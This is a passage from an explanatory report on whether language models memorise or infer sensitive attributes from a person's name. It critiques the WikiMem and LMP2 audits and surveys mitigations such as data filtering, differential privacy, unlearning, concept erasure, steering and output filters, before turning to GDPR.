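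The formula also puts common values at a disadvantage, so WikiMem can miss an attribute because it is common. If the model already assigns "Catholic" a probability of 50% for similar names, the score for "Catholic" can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, even if the person's own name raises that probability to 100%. A wrong value whose probability triples from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 scores log 3, or 1.10, and ranks higher.

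### Results by model size

Staufer tested models on 200 people with Wikidata entries, half with a high web presence and half with a low one. The tests covered only five of the 243 properties: occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. The table shows results for the half with a low web presence. The memorisation rate is the average share of wordings for which a true value came first. Model names include the number of weights, in millions (M) or billions (B).

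| Model | Memorisation rate | People with no memorised facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 31 of 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7% | 7 of 100 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.5% | 17 of 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 12 of 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.3% | 9 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 18.7% | 5 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Staufer concludes that memorisation increases with model size, but the evidence for these lesser-known people is mixed. The smallest model had the lowest rate, yet in three of the four families the largest model had a lower rate than the next largest. Staufer suggests that Mistral-Small's developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates. Association strength rose more steadily with size, from 2.73 for the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 for the largest LLaMA.

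Fame had a clearer effect. LLaMA 3.1-8B's rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. The rate for the well-known group rose above 80% when Staufer counted a fact as memorised if any of the 11 wordings succeeded. The looser count may be more relevant to privacy, because someone looking for a fact can try many wordings.

Adding true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates in every model. Staufer's explanation is that the added context makes several continuations plausible, which leaves less probability for the true one.

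These results provide little evidence about the most sensitive attributes, since the test left out religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. Names are also strong clues to gender, language and citizenship, so some of the "memorised" facts about lesser-known people may be guesses from the name that the comparison with similar names failed to filter out.

### Adapting the method to chat services

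Commercial chat services don't score sentences the auditor has written, so *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) turns the test into the fill-in task mentioned earlier.

A user enters their full name, chooses properties from a list of 50 and types in the true values. LMP2 shortens each value to its first two characters. If Samira Valdenholt enters "Lutheran", the model receives "Samira Valdenholt's religion is lu" and an instruction to output only the corrected last word. LMP2 repeats this with 20 random two-letter beginnings as decoys. It tests each of the 21 beginnings in five wordings, so one property with one true value takes 105 requests.

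LMP2 then ranks the words the model produced:

score = 0.95 × (*c* / *c*ₘₐₓ) + 0.05 × *p*

Here *c* is the number of times the model produced the word, *c*ₘₐₓ is the count for the most frequent word, and *p* is the word's average probability minus its probability for a generic "Person". If the model answered "Muslim" 12 times with *p* = 0.6 and "Christian" 6 times with *p* = 0.5, their scores would be 0.98 and 0.50.

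The correction for common answers affects only *p*, which has a weight of 5%. If the subtraction had reduced the *p* for "Muslim" to zero, that answer's score would have fallen only from 0.98 to 0.95. So LMP2 ranks answers almost entirely by how often they occur, even answers the model would give for anyone.

The user sees the top answers and a confidence score. Confidence is high when one answer dominates, even if it is wrong. When the service doesn't provide probabilities, each reply counts as a vote for its answer.

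### Public figures and invented names

Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models with 50 properties. For each property, they used 100 public figures with a value in Wikidata. They also made up 100 names and searched the web to check that nobody had them. The table shows precision, the share of the answers LMP2 selected that matched a recorded value:

| Model | Sexual orientation | Party membership | Religion | Political ideology | Medical condition |
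|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grok-3 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Command A | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

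Staufer and Morehouse report in their summary that the larger models reproduced religion, party membership and sexual orientation with precision "often" above 0.8, but their detailed results support this only for sexual orientation. For party membership, only GPT-5 exceeded 0.8, and for religion, no model exceeded 0.72. The figures for medical conditions come from people whose illness is public enough to appear in Wikidata, so they don't show that models can identify private illnesses.

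Some of the other scores look too high. Grok-3's precision for phone numbers was 0.91, yet Staufer and Morehouse list "+1", the North American dialling code, as a common default answer. For dates of birth, precision ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, but recall, the share of true values the model found, was 0.00 for every model. Under the paper's definitions, a correct answer raises both measures, so these figures can't all be right. The scoring program ignores numbers when it compares words and accepts answers that a separate model rates as similar in meaning. It may have accepted wrong dates and phone numbers because they resembled the correct ones.

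An invented person has no true values, so Staufer and Morehouse could compare only the models' confidence for these names. Most models were more confident about public figures, which the researchers take as evidence that their method separates real associations from guesses. But they built the invented names by combining first names and surnames from different origins, so a name like Samira Johansson carries conflicting cues, unlike most public figures' names. The prompts for public figures also included the first letters of true values, which the prompts for invented people could not. Either difference could raise confidence about public figures without any memorised facts.

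### GPT-4o's guesses about 303 people

Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose three properties, LMP2 queried GPT-4o, and the participant judged whether the answers were right. Overall, 45% of the top guesses were correct. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows the range of underlying success rates that would fit each result at the usual 95% level:

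| Attribute | Correct top guesses | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 101 of 107 | 94% | 88–97% |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 | 84% | 72–91% |
| Native language | 43 of 56 | 77% | 64–86% |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 | 72% | 59–82% |
| Religion or worldview | 14 of 33 | 42% | 27–59% |
| Blood type | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| Political ideology | 3 of 16 | 19% | 7–43% |
| Date of birth | 2 of 45 | 4% | 1–15% |
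| Medical condition | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0–30% |

The paper's text and table differ slightly. For example, the text gives 82.9% for sexual orientation and 74.3% for eye colour, while the table gives 83.6% and 72.2%. The table's percentages also imply 107 answers about gender, although it lists only 105 people who chose gender. None of these differences would change the conclusions.

The small samples matter more. Nine failures on medical conditions are compatible with a true success rate of almost a third, and only two people tested party membership. Staufer and Morehouse emphasise that GPT-4o guessed 11 of the 50 properties with at least 60% accuracy. Those 11 include the number of people the participant had killed (7 of 8 correct), where the right answer was presumably zero, and awards received, which only three people tested.

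The overall accuracy of 45% depends on which properties participants chose. Gender accounted for 101 of the roughly 420 correct guesses, and without it accuracy falls to about 40%. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone number and medical condition were among the properties that caused the most concern. Fewer than 3% of participants in the main study chose either, so the study provides little evidence about them.

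### More than base-rate guesses?

Staufer and Morehouse's main argument against base-rate guessing is that GPT-4o also did fairly well on less common traits, such as blue eyes. They call this comparison exploratory and accept that names may have influenced the answers.

The more serious problem is that LMP2's prompts included part of the answer. Five of them ended in "bl" for a participant with blue eyes and in "br" for one with brown eyes. A model with no information about either person could complete these as "blue" and "brown" and appear to have recognised both people.

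The decoys do little to prevent this. Each is a consonant and a vowel, in either order, or two vowels. English spelling allows 235 such pairs, and LMP2 picks 20 of them, so each has an 8.5% chance of being included. If a woman enters "female", her prompts always include "fe", but they include "ma" only about one time in 12. Pairs of consonants are never decoys, so the prompts for someone with blue eyes could not include "br", and the model never had the same help in answering "brown".

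The hint did not always determine the answer. Most of the 17 people who tested handedness were presumably right-handed, and their prompts would have included "ri", but GPT-4o's top answer was correct for only one of them. LMP2 ranks answers mainly by frequency, so a default answer such as "ambidextrous" can outweigh the five prompts containing the hint if the model gives it for many different decoys.

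An appendix to the paper compares LMP2's prompts with the original WikiMem method, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 public figures:

| Property | WikiMem | LMP2's prompts, 20 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| All five properties | 47.4% | 53.5% |
| Gender | 5.6% | 53.9% |
| Citizenship | 37.2% | 53.1% |
| Languages | 39.4% | 53.9% |
| Place of birth | 77.0% | 41.9% |
| Occupation | 77.6% | 64.8% |

The percentages are the share of wordings that met the test for memorisation. The hint may explain the near tenfold increase for gender, since "ma" or "fe" almost gives away the answer. The same model did much better on gender with LMP2's prompts, which counts against Staufer's suggestion that safety training explained WikiMem's low rate. The rates for place of birth and occupation fell, so the hint can't be the only difference between the methods.

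The researchers also varied the number of decoys from 0 to 50. The overall rate stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%, which they take as support for using 20. But the rate was almost the same with no decoys, when every prompt contained a correct hint, so the decoys were hardly testing the model. None of the runs left out the true letters, so the appendix doesn't show how much of the success depended on them.

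One way to test whether the name affects the answer would be to keep each participant's hint and replace the name with a generic "Person". LMP2 already includes the model's answers to its prompts for "Person". If "Person's eye colour is bl" produces "blue" as reliably as the same prompt with the participant's name, the name didn't contribute to the answer.

#### Signs of name cues and of memory

Even without the hint, GPT-4o would probably have done well on gender, because first names reveal it. Its 94% accuracy is clearly better than the roughly 62% it would have got by always answering "male", but it doesn't require any facts about a particular person. The 42% accuracy on religion may be no better than answering "Catholic" for everyone, because about half the participants lived in Portugal, Poland or Italy, where that is a good first guess.

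As noted earlier, GPT-4o was much more accurate for people who thought their names revealed their background, which also suggests that it used name cues. But the two groups may have chosen different properties, so their names may not explain the whole gap. Accuracy was similar for people who said their name was rare (45.6%) and those who said it was common (50.0%). If GPT-4o had mostly recalled facts about individuals, one might expect it to do better with rare names, which are easier to link to one person.

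The best evidence for memorisation is that GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the attributes that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% of the others. But many attributes that are easy to guess are also often online. Participants said they had seen or put their gender online in 93 of 107 cases. Leaving gender out reduces the gap from 29 percentage points to about 20.

GPT-4o got only 2 of 30 occupations and 4 of 23 academic degrees right, although participants said that 83% of the occupations and 87% of the degrees were online. It should have done better if it had learned a lot from participants' online profiles. But the failures don't rule out memorisation, because these answers are harder to guess than gender and LMP2 handles longer phrases badly. A better test would compare people who chose the same property, some with the information online and some without, but most properties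 in this study had too few participants for that.

The study gives good evidence that GPT-4o can produce correct attributes when given a person's name and the first two letters of the answer. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed with the name alone, or whether it had memorised anything about these people.

### What participants thought

Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation. They were unsure about 9% and saw no violation in the remaining 87%. Even among correct guesses, they considered only 5% violations. Their most common reaction was "neutral" (68%), followed by confusion and surprise. The share of violations was higher for sexual orientation (6 of 61) and medical conditions (1 of 9), but the medical figure is based on one person.

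Yet 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. Some said the data belonged to them, some worried about misuse, and one wanted it deleted because it "might be riddled with errors". Many of their reasons had little to do with whether the attributes they had tested were private.

These views are compatible, because a person may not care that a model can guess their eye colour but still want a say over what it produces about their health. The short explanation of the right to be forgotten that came before the question may also have increased support for erasure (the section on data protection law discusses this right). The number of violations was low partly because participants chose harmless properties, so it is weak evidence of how people would react if a model revealed an illness or a criminal conviction.

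### Problems with auditing a name

In their later paper, Staufer and colleagues describe nine problems that arose in the project. One is that an audit may not lead to any action. It can show Valdenholt that a model calls her Muslim, but she can't fix this unless the company offers a way to contest or remove the association.

A correct answer doesn't reveal where the model got it, but the researchers found that some readers treated correct outputs as proof of memorisation. Others thought LMP2 displayed memories that a chatbot had stored from earlier conversations, and some dismissed uncertain inferences as irrelevant to privacy. The researchers recommend that an audit state in advance what counts as an association and what its results can establish.

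Shared names are another problem. If two women are called Samira Valdenholt, an auditor using LMP2 can't tell which of them an answer concerns, and the results for someone with a famous namesake may mostly reflect the famous person. Adding "from Stuttgart" might identify the right person, but it could also lead the model to answer with stereotypes about people from Stuttgart. An auditor could run the test with and without the extra detail and report both results, but still wouldn't know which was closer to what the model associates with this particular person.

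Some attributes have several true values or change over time. A person may speak three languages, and the output may still include a former employer. Staufer and colleagues also note that their properties are mostly simple facts, while a damaging claim can be a matter of opinion, such as whether someone is good at their job. LMP2 has no true value to compare with such a claim. It also works only in English and the Latin alphabet, so its results may not apply to the same name in Arabic or Chinese script.

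People's choices about what to test also limit the evidence. For example, few tests cover medical conditions. Chatbots that search the web may give different answers from one day to the next even when the model hasn't changed, so an audit of such a chatbot has to record its date.

A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted suggested recording the model version, the date, the exact prompts, the number of requests and how consistently each answer appeared. Such a record would let someone else repeat the test, but it wouldn't show where an answer came from. LMP2's results also may not predict what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers queried GPT-4o through a developer interface, which has fewer safety filters than the consumer chatbot.

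### An audit for attributes nobody asked about

To find attributes that the prompts don't ask about, an auditor would have to examine the model's hidden states. This would mean applying a probe at the last token of Valdenholt's name, with the neutral prompts and controls described earlier. For a commercial model, the developer would have to run the test or give an independent auditor access.

The probe's result for one name means little without a comparison. The auditor could invent 199 other people called Samira, with surnames that suggest the same origins as Valdenholt and take a similar number of tokens. If the probe gives only three of them a higher probability of being Lutheran than Samira Valdenholt, she is in the top 2% of the 200 names. That would be some evidence of an association specific to her name. But an audit of 50 attributes would produce about one result this extreme by chance,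 so the auditor should repeat the test with new invented names before reporting the association.

This comparison would still not establish where the association comes from, because an unusual surname could affect the probe in ways the invented names don't. As with attribute inference, the most direct check would be to retrain the model without any text about Valdenholt, which is practical only for small models. Researchers would also have to find texts that describe her without naming her. They would need to train several models with her texts and several without, because random differences in training can change a probe's result.

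For a large model, the auditor could compare an older version, trained before any text about Valdenholt appeared, with a newer one. Suppose a probe fitted to the older model gives Valdenholt a 10% probability of being Lutheran, and a probe fitted to the newer model gives her 40%. If the average for the invented people named Samira rises from 10% to 18%, general changes account for 8 of the 30 percentage points. The other 22 are the best estimate of what the newer model learned about her, though the two versions can differ in many ways that affect real and invented names differently.

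The audit also has to protect its users. LMP2 keeps full values in the user's browser but sends the model's provider the user's name and the first two letters of each value. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method doesn't protect participants from the provider. The decoy letter pairs do little to hide the true values, because few random pairs begin the name of a religion, and a pair of consonants such as "ch" must come from a true value.

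A safer audit would test the same list of religions for everyone and return all the scores. Valdenholt could then compare the scores with her religion on her own computer, without disclosing it to anyone. This would also remove the hint that made LMP2's results hard to interpret. Researchers who want to measure accuracy would still need true values, but they could collect them from volunteers separately from the queries, or use invented people whose biographies they add to the training data.

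The provider would still receive her name, and a curious employer could run the same audit on her. LMP2 asks users to promise not to look up other people. Checking users' identities would be more effective, but it would mean collecting documents from people who came because they were worried about their personal data.

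## Removing or suppressing sensitive attributes

A developer who wants to keep a model from exposing Samira Valdenholt's religion can intervene at four points. They can remove the texts that mention it (the source), keep it out of the hidden state at her name (the encoding), stop it from influencing other answers (the use), or stop the model from writing it (the statement). Intervening at one point can leave the others unchanged.

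### Filtering the training data

Before training, developers can search the data for personal details and delete them. This works best for details with a fixed format. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, wrote search patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and ran them on the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens. They checked a sample by hand and estimated that 77% of the 16.4 million strings flagged as email addresses were genuine, but only 22% of the 1.3 million flagged as ordinary US phone numbers. For example, the number 2147483647, a common limit in computer programs, looks like a Dallas phone number. They did not measure how many genuine details the patterns missed.

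Personal details that remain in the training data can reappear in a model's output. Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B the text that came before each of 483 genuine personal details, and the model reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly.

A search pattern can find an email address by its @ sign, but no pattern can reliably find mentions of religion or illness. The sentence "She met her husband at the mosque on Elm Street" suggests a religion without any such marker. Software that interprets the text might catch it, but Subramani and colleagues consider such tools too slow for collections of this size. A filter that deleted every mention of a named person's religion would also delete much of what the model should learn about popes and imams. Deleting only the texts about Valdenholt would not remove the cue that the name itself provides.

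Developers also remove duplicates, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Staufer cites research in which this significantly reduced memorisation, but it doesn't protect everyone who is mentioned only once. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted email addresses into training text, each in only one place, and GPT-2-XL still reproduced some of them. When they trained it on ten times as many addresses, it reproduced up to 7.5 times as many of the original ones.

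Training on texts about people with similar names can make a model more likely to reproduce a person's email address that it saw earlier in training. Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that a model began to reproduce only some time after training on them. When they removed later texts containing the same names and repeated that part of the training, the model no longer reproduced 167 of them. The effect may be weaker for religion, because email addresses often consist of a person's name.

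Developers' tests can miss learned attributes. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports finding no personal information in outputs that closely matched the training text. But a model that learned Valdenholt's religion from a newspaper profile and stated it in different words would pass this test.

### Differentially private training

The limit that differential privacy places on the influence of any one record has an exact definition. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

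P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

In differential privacy, the smaller ε is, the less any single record can change the probability of an outcome. The parameter δ allows for a tiny probability that this limit fails. To train a model with differential privacy, developers cap each training example's effect on the weights at every step and then add random noise.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. Ignoring δ, including a record can make an outcome at most *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a text about Valdenholt was in the training data. What they learn from the model can justify raising that estimate to at most 88%, or to at most 45% if they started at 10%.

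However, a record in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that the guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε for a group of *k* records. If two sequences mention Valdenholt's religion, the limit rises from 7.4 to 55. With seven sequences, it exceeds a million, which offers no practical protection. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately.

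Google's researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, but they detected some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. However, VaultGemma answered only 11% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B.

Models trained with differential privacy may also make false statements in place of facts they did not learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J further on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For AI topics that were new to the model, the original articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training, 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16, and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8. In a separate experiment, models trained with differential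 privacy learned a fact only if it occurred several times in the training data. This would help protect a private person mentioned only once, but the model might still make up a religion for her.

Differential privacy does not prevent inferences from patterns in the population. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of Rick, a smoker whose insurer raises his premiums after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have reached the same conclusion without his data, so it did not violate his privacy as differential privacy defines it. Similarly, a model can learn that most Samiras are Muslim without depending on any one of them. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) notes that a ban on all such inferences would prevent most scientific research. Differential privacy therefore limits memorised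 associations but does not remove name cues. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, it hardly reduced inferences about ethnicity.

### Unlearning a named person

Retraining a large model for every removal request is impractical, so most research on unlearning focuses on approximate methods that adjust the existing weights. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less probable.

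Staufer points out that these methods assume someone has already listed what the model should forget. Benchmarks avoid the problem by supplying the list. TOFU uses 200 invented authors, so researchers can compare the result with a model that never trained on the ones to be forgotten. RWKU uses real public figures but mainly tests simple facts such as occupation and date of birth. *GONE* (2026) takes real-world facts from public databases and tests them with direct questions, rewordings and questions that combine several facts. Such variations matter because supposedly forgotten facts could still emerge through multi-step questions, and were often easy to recover, when *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six methods on three models.

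Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for traces in the hidden states. They trained probes to tell whether a text was among those the model was supposed to forget. They then estimated how much of this information was present both before and after unlearning. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds. The output score measures how closely the model's answers match those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors:

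| Method | Llama: output score | Llama: bits left | Gemma: output score | Gemma: bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

All five approximate unlearning methods left more traces than retraining, and the output score did not reliably indicate how many remained. On Gemma, RMU, which changes the model's internal representations of the forgotten text, had a worse output score than NPO but left less than a third as much information. Models with more traces were more vulnerable to attempts to recover the forgotten material, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71.

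These traces show that a text was on the list to forget, but they don't show that the model still encodes an author's religion. Goel and colleagues leave sensitive attributes to future work. Their measure counts only information that the original and altered models share, so a method could mark forgotten people by scrambling the model's hidden states for them in a new, recognisable way without raising the score. The models learned about the invented authors in a short extra round of training, so the results may not apply to facts learned from many pages during the main training.

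Removing some people's data and retraining can also expose other people's. Borkar and colleagues removed every email address that their model had reproduced, retrained it and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The new model reproduced other addresses, and new ones stopped appearing only after four rounds of removal. Models retrained without removing anything revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences in training didn't explain the result. The newly exposed addresses were already relatively easy for the original model to predict.

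Even perfect unlearning might not give Valdenholt what she wants. The goal of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on texts about her, and such a model would still guess attributes such as her religion from her first name. If she is Lutheran and the model had learned this, unlearning could make it more likely to describe her as Muslim.

### Replacing names before the model processes them

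A company can replace names in a prompt before sending it to a model. If the prompt contains "Person A" instead of "Samira Valdenholt", the model cannot use her name to retrieve facts or guess an attribute, so it encodes nothing that depends on the name. This also works with closed models.

Even with a person's name removed, the rest of the text may identify them or suggest their religion. "The engineer who designed the Elm Street footbridge" might describe only one person, and a model can infer attributes from someone's posts without a name. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple anonymisation offered too little protection. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, models still treated anonymous candidates differently when their CVs mentioned a historically Black college.

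The software also has to catch nicknames, misspellings, usernames and email addresses. Substituting a realistic name such as Emily Carter replaces one set of name cues with another. A neutral label avoids this and works well for correcting the grammar of a letter, but a model can't summarise the career of "Person A" unless the prompt describes it. Replacement also doesn't protect Valdenholt when someone types her name into a chatbot without the software.

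### Erasing an attribute from the hidden state

Concept erasure leaves the name in the prompt and edits the hidden states instead. The simplest version, called projecting out a direction, is the edit from Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments with the midpoint set to zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Afterwards, every hidden state has the value zero along the direction *u*, but a new probe may find the attribute along another direction.

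*LEACE* (2023) shows that making the average hidden state the same for every group is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear probe from predicting the attribute with a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for convex losses, including the one used to fit logistic regression.

If Muslims and non-Muslims have the same average hidden state, a linear probe trained with a convex loss can't do better than giving everyone the same score. The probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average hidden state, so both groups get the same average score. Because the loss is convex, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score, so varying the scores within a group doesn't help. If the average hidden states differ, a probe can reduce the logistic loss by putting a little weight on the difference.

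The method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

*h*′ = *h* − [*w* · (*h* − *m*) / (*w* · *d*)] *d*, where *w* = Σ⁻¹*d*

Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, *m* is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The edit moves each hidden state along *d*, so the difference between the group averages becomes *d* − *d* = 0. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to projecting out a single direction when the hidden state's numbers are uncorrelated and have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

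LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes and the data used to fit the edit. Later layers of a language model are not linear, so they might still use what remains of the attribute. The LEACE paper therefore also applies the edit to every layer in turn.

#### How birthplace brings religion back

Suppose a simplified hidden state has only two numbers. The first is about 1 for people born in Egypt and 0 for people born in Germany. The second is about 1 for Muslims and 0 for everyone else. Both vary randomly around these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sample contains 100 people from each country, and 90 of the Egyptians and 10 of the Germans are Muslim.

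The average is (0.9, 1) for Muslims and (0.1, 0) for the others, so *d* = (0.8, 1). Erasing this difference leaves only one combination of the two numbers, the first minus 0.8 times the second:

| Group | People | Average value left |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims born in Egypt | 90 | 0.2 |
| Others born in Egypt | 10 | 1.0 |
| Muslims born in Germany | 10 | −0.8 |
| Others born in Germany | 90 | 0 |

Muslims and non-Muslims now both average 0.1, so a logistic regression fitted to everyone can't distinguish them. But among people born in Egypt, Muslims average 0.2 and the others 1.0. Someone who knows a person's birthplace can still identify their religion with a balanced accuracy of 94%.

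The edit has also damaged useful knowledge. Before it, the first number gave a person's birthplace with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, the best guess is right only 69% of the time, because most Egyptians are at 0.2 and most Germans at 0. A model edited like this might confuse people's birthplaces while still encoding their religion. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers and may also encode birthplace elsewhere, so the damage could be smaller.

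One alternative is to erase only the second number. This leaves birthplace intact, and the hidden state then contains no information about religion beyond what can be inferred from birthplace. But guessing that every Egyptian is Muslim and every German is not would still be right for 90% of the sample.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict is unavoidable when two attributes are correlated. Suppose an edit gives Muslims and non-Muslims the same average within each country, *E* for Egypt and *G* for Germany. The overall average is then 0.9*E* + 0.1*G* for Muslims and 0.1*E* + 0.9*G* for non-Muslims. These are equal only if *E* = *G*, in which case no linear probe can tell the countries apart either.

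He and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays rather than text. After they used LEACE to erase one attribute, all four models used for the photographs still encoded it among people with the same value of a second attribute. The usual test, which looks at everyone together, understated the remaining information more when the two attributes were strongly correlated. In language models, a first name could play the same role as birthplace in the example, so the earlier controls for shared names and countries are also needed after erasure.

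### Steering a model towards discretion

Researchers can try to change whether a model discloses an attribute instead of removing it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, published in April 2026, examined how four models represent whether sharing information is appropriate. A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist, for example, but not with friends at a dinner party. The study drew on contextual integrity, a theory in which the appropriateness of a disclosure depends on factors including the type of information, the recipient and the conditions under which someone shared it.

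Probes distinguished appropriate from inappropriate sharing almost perfectly in the study's own examples. Yet when Llama-3.1-8B played a character who had been told a secret, it revealed private information in 85 of 200 scenarios (42.5%). Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios, so if all the leaks occurred in the other half, the model failed in 85 of the 100 scenarios where sharing was inappropriate.

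The researchers then found separate directions for information type, recipient and conditions, and steered the model along all three at once, which reduced leaks to 0.5%. The paper also gives 5% in places, but only 0.5% matches the 98.8% reduction it reports. On an existing privacy benchmark, the same method reduced leaks from 24.1% to zero for Llama-3.1 but increased them from 23.7% to 43.3% for Llama-2.

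Steering also made the model nearly useless for other tasks. On 200 ordinary requests, its average helpfulness fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. Steering at half strength still lowered it to 1.04. A model that can't give useful answers will also disclose little private information, but an automated judge rated 90% of the steered replies in the study's own scenarios as appropriate. A company would have to detect when privacy is at stake and steer the model only then.

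The prompts in these scenarios stated the secrets, so the study shows that steering can reduce disclosure of information the model has just processed. It did not test attributes that a model associates with a name, and the method does not remove them from the hidden state.

### Refusals and output filters

Finally, developers can block the model from stating the attribute. They can train it to decline questions about a named person's religion, or run a separate program that checks each reply and blocks or rewrites it. These measures take fewer resources than full retraining, and they can stop a model from presenting a guess about Valdenholt as a fact. They also cover false attributes, which deleting her data would not prevent.

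Refusals and output filters don't remove a sensitive attribute from the model. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that information a model declines to give can remain readable in its hidden states. A filter that looks for the word "Muslim" also misses indirect hints and changes in tone. A filter that blocks every statement about religion stops users from asking about the Pope, and one that blocks a person's name affects everyone who shares it.

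Goel and colleagues tested a filter based on hidden states instead of words. It uses one probe on the original model and another on the model after unlearning. Each estimates the probability that a question concerns something the model was supposed to forget. If the two probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

risk = ½(*p*₁ + *p*₂)(1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|)

The risk is high only when both probabilities are high, which suggests that unlearning failed for that question. For one invented author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, giving a risk of 0.82. For another, they were 0.95 and 0.17, giving 0.12. Declining high-risk questions raised the output score of the Llama model treated with RMU from 0.72 to 0.83, with little loss of general ability. However, the filter needs the original model's hidden states for every question, so a company using it would have to keep running a model that still contains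 the information unlearning was meant to remove.

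## Data protection law and decisions about deployment

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If a trained model contains personal data about Samira Valdenholt, its developer has legal duties to her for as long as it keeps the model. If the model contains none, her rights cover only the texts used in training, the prompts that mention her and the answers the model gives. European authorities disagree about whether trained models contain personal data.

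### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model does not store personal data. The paper splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments is information about Ms Müller, and the learned link between the last two reflects only how often "ller" follows "Mü". The EU's Court of Justice has treated exam answers, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or their property. The Commissioner finds nothing in a model's weights that does so. The paper adds that a model's output can match its training text by coincidence, and that extracting training data takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal.

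Geva and colleagues found that a name's tokens start with few associations and that the model's layers add most of them later, so the argument about tokens is wrong about where the information is. If a model correctly gives a public figure's date of birth, its weights almost certainly contain something that connects the name to the date, and anyone can obtain the date by asking. The point about coincidence is stronger, because if a model calls Valdenholt Muslim only because of her first name, its answer is no evidence that the weights contain anything about her.

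The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes the opposite view to Hamburg's. It argues that the prompt is what identifies a person in the model, and would ask for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt. This fits the research on recall, which finds that a name in the prompt makes the model retrieve the facts associated with it.

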